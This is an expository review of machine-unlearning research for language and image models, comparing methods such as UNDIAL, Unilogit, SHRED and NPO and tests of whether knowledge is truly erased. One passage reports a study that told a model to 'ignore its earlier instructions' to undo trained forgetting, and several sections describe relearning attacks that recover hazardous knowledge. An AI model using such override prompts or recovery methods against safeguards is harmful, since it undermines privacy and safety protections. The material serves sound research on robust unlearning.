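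These results show no sign of progressive misalignment, but the benchmarks did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests. Real user messages may have a smaller effect than a fixed cue. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a message unrelated to the previous answer produced almost no training signal. Real messages also vary, so any small effects they have are less likely to add up in one direction than those of the same word repeated at every update. But users can deliberately steer the model in one direction, and the researchers warn that the method can't distinguish such attempts from honest feedback.

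## Editing a model's own predictions to make it forget

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something it has learned. Under privacy laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand that a company delete their data, and programmers have sued AI companies over models that reproduce their code. The data to be forgotten are called the forget set, and the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same are called the retain set.

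Ideally, a model would be made to forget data by retraining it from scratch without that data, known as the forget set. Doing this for every request would cost far too much, so researchers try to approximate the result with a short period of extra training, called machine unlearning. One approach takes the model's own prediction, lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, keeps the rest, and trains the model to match the edited version. Its supporters argue that this target gives training a clear end point and leaves most of the model's other predictions unchanged.

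### Why reversed training has no natural end

The simplest alternative is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the loss rises. If y is the token to forget, a unit step changes the logits by

−(1 − p_y) for y, and +p_i for every other token i

This push is weakest when the model has memorized y most strongly. If the model gives y a probability of 0.999, the step lowers its logit by only 0.001. Once the probability has fallen to 0.001, every further step lowers the logit by 0.999. The loss has no upper limit, so this continues for as long as training does, and each step also changes weights that the model uses for other things.

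When a self-target gives y zero probability, by contrast, the slope p_y − q_y equals p_y, so the push is strong at first and fades as p_y approaches zero.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), a popular refinement of gradient ascent, multiplies the gradient for each answer by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. At the usual β of 0.1, this slows the process only a little. Once an answer is a thousand times less likely than at the start, the multiplier has fallen only from 1 to 0.67.

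In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent and NPO on GPT-Neo, a small language model, using passages it was known to have memorised. At the strongest setting of gradient ascent, the model no longer reproduced the passages, but its output was almost entirely repetition. NPO worked well at a mild setting, but at a stronger one, a score for how closely the model's text resembles human text fell from 0.718 to 0.026.

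### Ways to edit one prediction

The most direct edit is to delete the option and rescale the others:

q_y = 0,  q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)

Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, make an image classifier forget a whole class by deleting that class from the classifier's own predictions and training on the result. They found that when a network has never seen a class, it scatters pictures of that class among the classes they most resemble. Training on the edited predictions has a similar effect. A second loss, dimensional alignment, moves the network's internal features for the forgotten images towards the features it uses for other classes. Training alternates between a forgetting pass and a pass on correctly labelled images from the retain set.

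UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token to be forgotten, which multiplies the token's odds by e^(−γ). The effect on the token's probability depends heavily on where it starts. With γ = 5, a probability of 0.60 drops to 0.01, but a probability of 0.999 drops only to 0.87, so that token remains the model's first choice. Strongly memorised text therefore needs a larger γ.

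Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove this constant. They set the token's logit to

log( Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) / (|V| − 1) )

where |V| is the number of options. This gives the token a probability of exactly 1/|V|, however high it was before. They choose this value because it represents complete uncertainty, and because untrained models give nearly uniform predictions. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it is less than 0.001%, so Unilogit is almost the same as deletion.

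If a deleted token had a probability of 0.999, rescaling makes every other token a thousand times more likely, including nonsensical ones. This matters a lot in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents PROD, a method designed for code. To limit this effect, PROD deletes the token and rescales, then keeps only enough of the most likely remaining tokens to make up at least 80% of the probability, and rescales again.

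Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) and has to forget the first. The methods produce these targets:

| Edit | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Delete and rescale | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 5 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Unilogit | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| PROD | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

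Unilogit looks mild here only because there are just four options. In every row, the second token stays 2.5 times as likely as the third, which is what supporters mean when they say these targets preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

None of these targets is quite what a model retrained without the forgotten data would predict. A model retrained without any text about a Korean novelist might still predict that she was born in Seoul, so deleting "Seoul" from the target trains the model to avoid a reasonable guess. The approximation is better for image classes, because a classifier retrained without a class has seen no examples that would lead it to predict that class.

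### Choosing which tokens to edit

A passage to be forgotten also contains punctuation, grammar and common phrases that the model should keep. When Dong and colleagues restricted UNDIAL to nouns and names, they got a better trade-off between forgetting and text quality.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, let the model's probabilities decide. Even in a memorised passage, names and dates usually have lower probabilities than the words around them. SHRED works as follows:

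1. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the passage and gives a probability for each token in it.
2. The method sets aside the first few tokens, which are hard to predict only because they have little context.
3. Of the remaining tokens, it marks the half with the lowest probabilities for forgetting.
4. At each marked position, it deletes the memorised token from the prediction and rescales.
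5. At every other position, the target is the starting model's own prediction, unchanged.
6. The student trains on all the positions together.

The copied targets in step 5 have no effect at first because the student already matches them. When forgetting disturbs the student's other predictions, the targets pull those predictions back. SHRED can therefore protect general abilities without a separate retain set.

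A stronger version also deletes the most likely alternatives, up to 90% of the probability, to make the model forget paraphrases too. In the four-token example, it would delete the first three tokens and leave only the fourth. In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens would remain, but the target would keep much less of the original prediction.

To save memory, SHRED compares the student and teacher on only the K most likely tokens. The published formula rescales the student's probabilities over the same K tokens as the target, which exclude the deleted token. A student that started as a copy of the teacher would then already match its target and never change. Since the experiments did produce forgetting, the code presumably includes the deleted token when rescaling the student's probabilities.

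### How much the models forget

Seo and colleagues test forgetting by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal features. Ordinary accuracy is an unreliable test because retraining only the network's last layer brought accuracy on the forgotten class down to 0%, even though the earlier layers were unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised the forgotten class 92.9% of the time before unlearning, 65.4% on a retrained network and 66.4% after their method, which caused no loss on the other classes. Using the edited self-target alone, without dimensional alignment, lowered the probe's accuracy to 71.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the full method lowered it from 47.6% to 26.0%, compared with 24.0% for retraining.

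On GPT-Neo, Dong and colleagues compared UNDIAL with the two methods that have no fixed target. The extraction score measures how much of the memorised text the model reproduces, and the text-quality score is the one that fell so sharply under NPO:

| Method | Extraction score | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, medium setting | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| NPO, mild setting | 0.114 | 0.685 |
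| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

UNDIAL is no better than NPO for mild forgetting, but it is more stable at stronger settings. They don't destroy the model, and raising γ from 10 to 30 changes very little. UNDIAL still makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 17 to 66 at γ = 10.

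Vasilev and colleagues tested Unilogit on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles for which a retrained model is available. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 63.3 on questions about the forgotten articles and 55.0 on questions about the retained ones. The retrained model scored 33.9 and 52.3, and the best-balanced Unilogit run scored 54.3 and 52.0. Unilogit's score on the forgotten articles was the lowest among methods that kept a similar level of retained knowledge, but it closed less than a third of the gap to the retrained model. A test of whether the forgotten articles had been in the training data also gave almost the same result as before unlearning.

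On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people that provides no retain set, Unilogit was much more effective. It lowered the score for forgotten people from 68.4 to 20.4, while the score for related knowledge fell from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO lowered these scores to 19.3 and 60.0. UNDIAL never lowered the score for forgotten people below 56.9. In a test on eBay's own data, Unilogit almost completely stopped a model from completing one seller's listings, and the model's score on other sellers' listings fell only from 80.8 to 78.2.

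Jiang and colleagues trained models to forget 100 copyrighted source code files. Four older methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, scored about 90% on their measure of forgetting but lost more than 60% of the model's programming ability. Some of the resulting models produced only line breaks. PROD kept much more of that ability on four code models. Given the opening of a forgotten file, its output overlapped with the real continuation by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method exceeded 0.3. That comparison included only models that had kept at least 60% of their programming score, so PROD's low overlap didn't come from breaking the model. Human judges also preferred its output in 76% to 92% of comparisons. The study doesn't compare PROD with a retrained model, so we can't tell from it whether PROD forgets too much.

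Hu and colleagues do make that comparison on several benchmarks. Hubble uses models that researchers trained from scratch with and without certain facts:

| Benchmark and measure | Before | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News, forgotten text reproduced | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 |
| MUSE-News, retained knowledge | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE-Books, forgotten knowledge | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
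| MUSE-Books, retained knowledge | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| Hubble, forgotten facts reproduced | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Hubble, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |

SHRED comes close to the retrained model on forgetting in all three cases. It did no damage on Hubble, but on MUSE-News the model lost almost 30% of its score on articles it was supposed to remember. General predictions inside the forgotten passages evidently don't protect specific knowledge about similar subjects, which a retain set is meant to do.

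The results support the claim about stopping points more strongly. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, SHRED's utility score stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of steps after training converged. Editing every token, which is close to what UNDIAL does, gave a worse trade-off than editing half of them.

One example from TOFU shows how hard it is to judge whether a model has forgotten something. The true birth date of an author called Rajeev Majumdar is June 9, 1951. The retrained model gave August 12, 1971, and the model treated with SHRED gave March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count the SHRED answer as invented, like the retrained model's, but its year is correct. The matching year could be a coincidence, or SHRED could have removed the day and month but not the year.

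### Whether the target should move

UNDIAL, PROD and SHRED compute their targets from the starting model, while Unilogit and the image method recompute theirs from the current model at every step.

Vasilev and colleagues argue that if unlearning is working, each step brings the model closer to the retrained one, so a target computed from the current model should be more accurate. They checked this on 100 passages from MUSE-News by measuring the KL divergence between each method's targets and the retrained model's predictions. Unilogit's targets got closer during training, while UNDIAL's frozen targets were no closer than the original model's predictions before unlearning. A version of Unilogit with frozen targets forgot less than the standard version at the same level of retained knowledge, though it did better than UNDIAL.

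By contrast, when Jiang and colleagues let PROD's target change during training, the model tended to collapse until it produced only the most frequent token, so they froze the target.

The slope formula suggests a possible reason. The following calculation doesn't come from either paper, and it assumes that training can change each logit independently. Under deletion, a unit step raises the logit of each surviving token i by

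q_i − p_i = p_i · p_y / (1 − p_y)

The increase is proportional to p_i, so tokens that are already likely gain the most. In the four-token example, the second, third and fourth logits rise by 0.375, 0.15 and 0.075. The second token started out 2.5 times as likely as the third. After one step, it is 2.5 × e^0.225, or about 3.1 times as likely.

This change was not part of the target, in which the ratio of the second token to the third was 2.5. A frozen target keeps that ratio, so later steps correct the overshoot. A moving target is rebuilt with the new ratio of 3.1, and the next step increases it further. If the steps are small and the target is always up to date, then by the time the forgotten token has fallen to 1%, the second token has more than 90% of the probability and is about 17 times as likely as the third. With a frozen target, the second token would have ended at 62.5%.

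PROD's second edit would make this worse. Once one surviving token has 80% of the remaining probability, the cut removes all the others and the target becomes a hard label. In code, tokens such as line breaks are plausible in many places, so they are often among the most probable survivors. Training would then raise the probability of the same few tokens at many positions, which could explain why the model settled on one of them.

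The calculation also applies to Unilogit, which uses reverse KL. This changes the speed of training but moves the logits in the same proportions. The retain set may have protected Unilogit on MUSE-News, because training also kept the model close to its starting predictions on other articles. The image method had similar protection from its passes on correctly labelled images, whereas PROD trained on the forget set alone. On RWKU, where Unilogit had no retain set, a higher learning rate lowered the score for forgotten people from 20.4 to 5.8 but also cut related knowledge from 65.7 to 43.2 and reasoning from 41.9 to 28.1. That fits the calculation, although forgetting too aggressively could do the same damage in other ways. Both teams may therefore be right, since a moving target can be more accurate but can also be dangerous unless something else keeps the model from drifting.

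### The order of the KL

Another weakness of reverse KL is that it is very slow to start on the tokens that the model has memorised best. With Unilogit's target and a vocabulary of 150,000, a unit step lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.999 by 0.019 under reverse KL and by 0.999 under forward KL. For a token with probability 0.90, the reductions are 1.27 under reverse KL and 0.90 under forward KL.

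Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, prove that this slope vanishes as a prediction approaches certainty, and measure the effect on the diffusion model LLaDA. Their frozen target is the starting model's prediction with the question hidden. Before unlearning, 92.2% of the tokens in the answers to be forgotten had a probability above 0.9. After nine passes over the data, 35.5% were still above 0.9 with reverse KL, compared to 8.5% with forward KL. Both figures had levelled off by then.

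Vasilev and colleagues found the opposite in their comparison, where reverse KL gave much better forgetting for the same amount of retained knowledge. They used different models and targets, and their models may have memorised the text less firmly. The better direction of KL probably depends on how certain the model is at the start, which a developer can measure before choosing.

### Forgetting with only the questions

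All the methods so far need a copy of the text that the model should forget, because that text determines which token to edit. A company may no longer have the text, or may not be allowed to use it. Two other methods need only questions about the subject.

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies self-distillation with privileged context to forgetting. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an instruction in its prompt, for example to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student is given only the question. At the start of the answer, it is trained to match the teacher's logits for the 1,000 tokens that the teacher rates highest.

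The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions about Harry Potter, together with some unrelated questions. On 500 test questions, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0. The general-knowledge score stayed at 61.5%, but the score on other retained questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals lowered the overlap only to 37.8. The results depended heavily on the instruction in the teacher's prompt. When it said not to answer any question, the overlap fell only to 25.6, and the score on retained questions dropped to 50.5.

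Training also made the behaviour harder to undo than prompting did. When Zhong and colleagues told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the overlap rose from 4.5 to 37.6 for the prompted teacher, but only from 6.0 to 7.3 for the student. Teaching a model to refuse is a different aim from imitating a retrained model, however, because a model that refuses must still recognise the subject. A model that had never read about Harry Potter would have no reason to refuse questions about him.

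Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, make deliberate use of the collapse that other researchers try to prevent. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, has the model answer each forget question several times, selects one of the answers and trains on it. Then the updated model answers again. The chance of selecting answer x is proportional to

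e^(r(x)/τ)

where r(x) is a reward and τ a temperature. In the experiments, the reward is one minus the overlap between x and the answer the model gave before unlearning, so the method favours answers that differ from the original. A second term in the loss trains the model on correct answers to other questions.

Training on rewards can lead to the same target as deletion without anyone editing a prediction. In the four-option example, the options could be whole answers, with a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the others. If each round draws two answers and selects one with the higher reward, the first answer wins only when both draws produce it. Its probability therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.60² = 0.36, and then to 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003 in the next three rounds. The other three keep their proportions on average, so the process approaches (0, 0.625, 0.25, 0.125), which is the target that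 deletion gives.

Scholten and colleagues prove a general version. For every forget question, the average of e^(r(x)) rises to its maximum and the variance of e^(r(x)) falls to zero, so all the model's answers end up with the highest possible reward, though they can still differ from each other. The theorem assumes that the starting model gives some probability to an answer with the maximum reward, that no question is in both the forget and retain sets, and that there are no errors from finite samples or imperfect fitting.

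The first assumption is easy to meet in theory, but the process can be slow in practice. If the original answer has a probability of 0.999, the two-draw process takes ten rounds to bring it down to 0.36. With real sampling, five draws would contain an alternative only about 0.5% of the time. The team reports that current language models' answers varied enough to avoid this problem.

The researchers tested Partial Model Collapse on TOFU with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, trying 100 settings for each method they compared. It gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, NPO and four other methods, though it needed more computation. It also leaked less of the forgotten information when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question or made the model begin with "The answer is:". With that opening, a model trained to say "I don't know" gave much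 of the information it was meant to have forgotten.

Another test suggests that pushing a specific answer down can reveal it. On 84 multiple-choice questions, NPO had often made the correct answer the least likely option, so an attacker could find it by picking the option with the lowest probability. Partial Model Collapse showed no such pattern. The researchers didn't test deletion, but setting an answer's target probability to exactly zero could produce the same pattern.

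The models often ended up giving invented answers, generic refusals or gibberish, because the method rewards them only for answering differently. The method doesn't need the true answer, but it compares each new answer with the model's original one, which will contain the private information if the model had memorised it.

Scholten and colleagues define success as removing information from the model's outputs. They leave resistance to relearning for future work. They also say it is a different and harder question whether their models are closer to a model that never saw the data.

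## Whether the knowledge is removed or only hidden

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information behind it. An edited self-target sets the model's predictions on the chosen prompts but doesn't constrain the internal features that produced the old answer. Once the prediction matches the target, p_i − q_i is zero for every token and training stops, even if those features remain.

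### How a fact can survive a change in the output

For example, a memorised token's logit might depend on two neurons. A "fact neuron" is active only when the model recalls this fact. Its activation is 1, and it adds 8 to the logit. A "general neuron" is active on many questions. Its activation is 3, and at first it adds nothing. Training changes each neuron's outgoing weight in proportion to its activation, so the neuron's contribution to the logit changes in proportion to its activation squared. Lowering the logit by 10 therefore takes 1 from the fact neuron's contribution and 9 from the general neuron's. The token disappears from the output, but the fact neuron still adds 7, so the token can come back if later training weakens the general neuron's effect.

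The probabilities left after an edit also come from a model that memorised the fact. Suppose a model has memorised that a little-known scientist was born in Lyon. It gives Lyon a probability of 0.90, Marseille 0.05, other French cities 0.04 and the rest of the world 0.01. Deleting Lyon and rescaling gives Marseille 0.50, other French cities 0.40 and the rest of the world 0.10. A model trained without any text about the scientist might not favour French cities, so this target preserves part of the information the edit was meant to remove.

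Defenders of output targets can argue that broader training data leave less room for knowledge to stay hidden. If the data include paraphrases, translations and questions that use a fact indirectly, erasing the fact might be the easiest way for training to satisfy all the targets at once. A fact that remained but affected none of those outputs would be of little use to anyone. Seo and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers gives this argument some support. Training on the edited self-target alone, with no extra loss on internal features, lowered a probe's accuracy on the forgotten class about four fifths of the way to the level for a retrained network. But the experiment didn't test whether brief retraining would bring the class back.

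### What each test can show

Researchers look for a supposedly forgotten fact in several ways:

| Test | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or multi-step questions | The model changed only on familiar wording | A refusal looks like forgetting |
| Repeated sampling | The answer still has some probability | Some correct answers are lucky guesses |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | Forgetting depended on small weight changes | Rounding can damage the whole model |
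| Relearning | The fact returns faster than a new model learns it | Retraining may teach the fact again |
| Probe | Internal features still carry a trace | The model may not use that trace |
| Activation patching | Another model can still use the internal features | Damage can look like erasure |

A multi-step question, such as one asking for the capital of the country where someone was born, tests whether the model can use a fact without stating it. In work cited in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), simple paraphrases alone raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

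A relearning test needs a comparison model that never saw the data, because any model improves when it trains on the answers. Dorna and colleagues fine-tune the unlearned model and the comparison model on the forget set for one pass, then divide the comparison model's gain by the unlearned model's gain. If the comparison model gains 10 points and the unlearned model gains 40, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the unlearned model was recovering something it already had. They applied this test to models from eight unlearning methods, including UNDIAL. Among the models that appeared to have forgotten the data and were still useful, the ratio averaged 0.48 when gains were measured by overlap with the true answers. A stricter test retrains the model on one part of the forget set and tests it on the rest, so that the retraining never supplies the tested answers.

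Quantization can undo forgetting because rounding each weight to one of a few values may erase small weight changes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested this on a model that had used NPO to forget a set of books. Its score on questions about the books was 2.1 at full precision and 30.3 at 4 bits per weight. Hu and colleagues' retrained model, which had never read the books, scored 28.9 on the same benchmark. The score of 2.1 was therefore misleadingly low, and the jump to 30.3 doesn't show that the NPO model knew more about the books than the retrained one. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, NPO's score was the same at 4 bits as at full precision.

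Probes raise the opposite problem, because they can detect information that has little to do with a model's output. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to tell memorised passages from paraphrases and tested it on an unseen passage. On a small test network, the probe's accuracy stayed at 100% after each of five unlearning methods. It was still 92.2% after the researchers trained a model to imitate one that had never memorised the text. However, when they shuffled the labels on their 70-million-parameter model and took the best layer, 5% of trials scored above 92.9%, so 92.2% would be within the range of chance for that model.

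Rupa and Andy also removed the probe's direction from one layer of this 70-million-parameter model. The probe's advantage over a control fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model kept reciting the text. A trace that a probe can find may therefore not help the model recall the passage.

### Moving one model's internal states into another

Activation patching addresses this weakness by checking whether a working model can use what the unlearned model still contains. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They compare three versions of a model: the original, one retrained without the forget set, and the unlearned one. Their forget set is 400 questions and answers about the invented authors in TOFU. The test works as follows:

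1. The original model reads a question and its true answer. The researchers record the log-probability it gives to the key phrase, such as a name or a birthplace.
2. At one layer, they replace the original model's internal states with the retrained model's states for the same text, but only at the positions that predict the key phrase. The original model's later layers then finish the calculation.
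3. They measure how far the phrase's average log-probability per token falls. Call this drop Δ₁. They repeat the replacement at each layer and keep the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05.
4. They do the same with the unlearned model's states, which gives a drop of Δ₂.
5. For each layer they divide Δ₂ by Δ₁, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average across layers with Δ₁ as the weight.

In symbols, the score for one example is

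UDS = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

and the model's score is the average over all examples. At 0, the original model can still get the answer from the unlearned model's states. At 1, those states are no more use to it than the retrained model's.

In one example, about an author of historical fiction, the unlearned model had been trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. At one of the later layers, the retrained model's states lowered the log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The whole example scored 0.209. When the researchers instead decoded each layer directly with the original model's output layer, the same example scored 0.801, which looks like near-complete erasure. They think unlearning had shifted the internal states into a form that the output layer couldn't decode but the remaining layers could still use.

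Among models with known training histories, the score was higher, as it should be, for the model that had seen less of the forget set. A model that had never seen 10% of the set scored 0.153, and one that had never seen half of it scored 0.496. Lee, Kim and Jo also compared 30 models trained on the forgotten facts with 30 trained without them. In random pairs with one model from each group, the model trained without the facts had the higher score 97.1% of the time.

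An average score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type.

### UNDIAL's mixed result

UNDIAL, which lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten, had the highest depth score of eight methods and the second-lowest privacy score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

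| Method | What training does | UDS | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Matches the model's own edited prediction | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | Prefers an invented answer to the true one | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Uses a simplified form of NPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | Pushes internal states in a random direction | 0.667 | 0.711 |
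| NPO | Makes the true answer less likely | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | Uses "I don't know" as the label | 0.251 | 0.000 |

The privacy score comes from membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's confidence to guess whether a passage was in its training data. For each of four attacks, let A be the chance that the attack ranks a training passage above a new one, and A_r the same figure for the retrained model. The score is

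1 − |A − A_r| / A_r

with a minimum of zero, and the researchers combine the four scores with a harmonic mean. If A_r is 0.5, which is pure guessing, a score of 0.091 means that A is about 0.95 or about 0.05. Either figure is bad for privacy. At 0.95 the model is still unusually confident about the forgotten passages. At 0.05 it is unusually unconfident about them, and an attacker can spot them by reversing the guess.

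The overall ranking gives a clue about what happened. Lee, Kim and Jo take the harmonic mean of forgetting F, privacy P and utility U, and before they added UDS to the ranking UNDIAL's result was 0.088:

3 / (1/F + 1/P + 1/U) = 0.088

With P = 0.091, 1/F + 1/U must be about 23, so either F or U was below 0.09. A very low F would mean that the model still gave its memorised answers, which is hard to reconcile with the highest depth score. A very low U is more likely. U depends on performance on other questions and on whether answers about the forgotten authors are readable. This is inferred from the published totals, because the ranking doesn't list F and U separately.

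A high UDS is weak evidence of clean removal if the model was badly damaged, because broken internal states prevent the original model from producing the answer just as erased ones do. The score is also capped at 1, so a model that matches the retrained one can get the same score as a model that has gone much further. Lee, Kim and Jo warn about this and recommend checking utility alongside UDS.

The ranking is also limited to one Llama model with a billion parameters, which learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning and may store that information differently from facts it learned in pre-training. The ranking includes one configuration of each method, which the researchers chose without considering UDS. They also fixed the size of UNDIAL's logit reduction at γ = 10, so a smaller or larger reduction might have done better.

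Dorna and colleagues got quite different results for UNDIAL on the same benchmark with a Llama model of the same size. They tried three values of γ and chose the settings by forgetting and utility:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

UNDIAL ranked third of eight overall, with a score of 0.42. When only forgetting and utility counted, it ranked seventh with 0.40, and GradDiff rose from last to first. GradDiff's rise shows why more forgetting is a poor goal. It forgot three times as much as the retrained model by this measure, and its unusual behaviour revealed which data it had forgotten. UNDIAL stayed close to the retrained model on forgetting, but these scores measure only outputs, so they can't show whether it removed the facts.

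Fan and colleagues did not test UNDIAL. The closest of the twelve methods they tested is ELM, which trains a model to match a copy of its original self that has been told to act like a novice. This is much like DUET, which used a prompted teacher to make a model forget Harry Potter. On open-ended questions about hazardous biology, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 70% correctly. This fell to 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO, but NPO also damaged the model's ability to write coherent answers. ELM had almost no resistance to adversarial prompts. ELM's results are a warning about prompted teachers in general, though DUET could behave differently.

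### Suppression on top of intact knowledge

Two unlearning studies help explain how hidden knowledge comes back. Neither tested UNDIAL, Unilogit or another method that uses an edited self-target, but their findings probably apply to these methods too, because most of the methods they tested also work by changing outputs.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how each neuron affects the probability of a forgotten answer. They multiply the neuron's activation h by the slope of the answer's probability P with respect to it:

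influence = h · ∂P/∂h

A neuron's influence is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it works against it. If unlearning erased the fact, positive influence should shrink. But in most of the models tested, negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank. The neurons that begin to work against the answer are called "spurious unlearning neurons". The general neuron in the two-neuron example does the same thing.

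They then retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts, which concerned well-known people, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the tested facts had been 0% before retraining. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose to 68% after gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 18% after NPO. RMU acts directly on internal states, so its result shows that changing those states does not guarantee removal.

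Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions, unrelated to the forgotten facts, brought accuracy to between 14% and 33% for the six existing methods. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge was only hidden than it seems. The researchers treat an accuracy of about a third as random guessing, so a model that had stopped avoiding the right answers and started guessing could produce the same figures. They also didn't compare the results with those of a model that had never learned the facts.

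Yang and colleagues' remedy is to penalize growth in negative influence, which forces training to reduce the positive influence instead. When they added this penalty to GradDiff and then retrained the model on 10% of the facts, its accuracy on the rest was 15%, compared with 48% for GradDiff alone. The model's general ability was almost the same in both cases.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in terms of directions in a model's internal states rather than neurons. Principal component analysis separates a few dominant directions, which account for most of the variation in those states, from many minor ones. Unlearning mainly moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the dominant directions. Brief retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions.

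Their simplified theory predicts this pattern. Let σ_k² be the variance along direction k. Unlearning produces an average squared change roughly proportional to σ_k², and after T steps of retraining the share reversed is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a constant. If c·T is 0.3, a direction with a variance of 10 recovers 95% of the way, while one with a variance of 0.1 recovers 3%. Training makes its changes where they have the most effect on the output, and these are the same places where retraining can undo them most quickly.

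To test recovery, the researchers retrained on 80% of a set of cybersecurity questions and tested on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. Restricting RMU to minor directions lowered the score after retraining only to 53.9%. This restriction worked much better when combined with a technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The best combination, built on a different unlearning method, scored 25.9% before retraining and 31.6% after. Its general-knowledge score was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

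### Old weights and fresh weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly direct test of the claim that a good enough output target could force real removal. They trained models to match the predictions of a model that had never seen the unwanted data, which is a better target than any edited version of a model's own predictions.

The researchers used two small test cases. In one, a 100-million-parameter model that had learned equal amounts of English and Korean had to forget Korean. In the other, a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four operations of arithmetic had to forget multiplication and division. For each case, the researchers also trained an ideal teacher without the unwanted skill. They then trained two students to match the teacher's full probability distributions on data that included both wanted and unwanted material.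 One student started from the weights of the model that had the skill, and the other started from random weights.

Both students learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then retrained each on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point. The student with the old weights regained the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the ideal teacher.

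The two students had the same target and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A student that already has the features for multiplication can match the target by disconnecting them from its answers. After that, the gradients are close to zero, so training doesn't remove the features. A student with random weights never had those features, and a teacher that can't multiply provides no training signal to build them. The starting weights therefore matter more than the formula for the target. An edited self-target can at best approximate the predictions of a model that never saw the data, and even a near-perfect match to those predictions left the old skill easy to recover. The evidence comes from small models and broad skills, though, so single facts in large models might behave differently.

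Developers don't usually have an ideal teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to give nearly uniform predictions on the unwanted material. It lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The MaxEnt model quickly regained the unwanted skill when retrained. A new network trained from random weights on that model's outputs was far more resistant to relearning the skill, in some cases almost as resistant as a model that had never learned it. Training a new network this way worked less well when the teacher was poor. A teacher made with another unlearning method, RMU, had 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 7% on the unwanted ones, and its student relearned the unwanted skill more easily.

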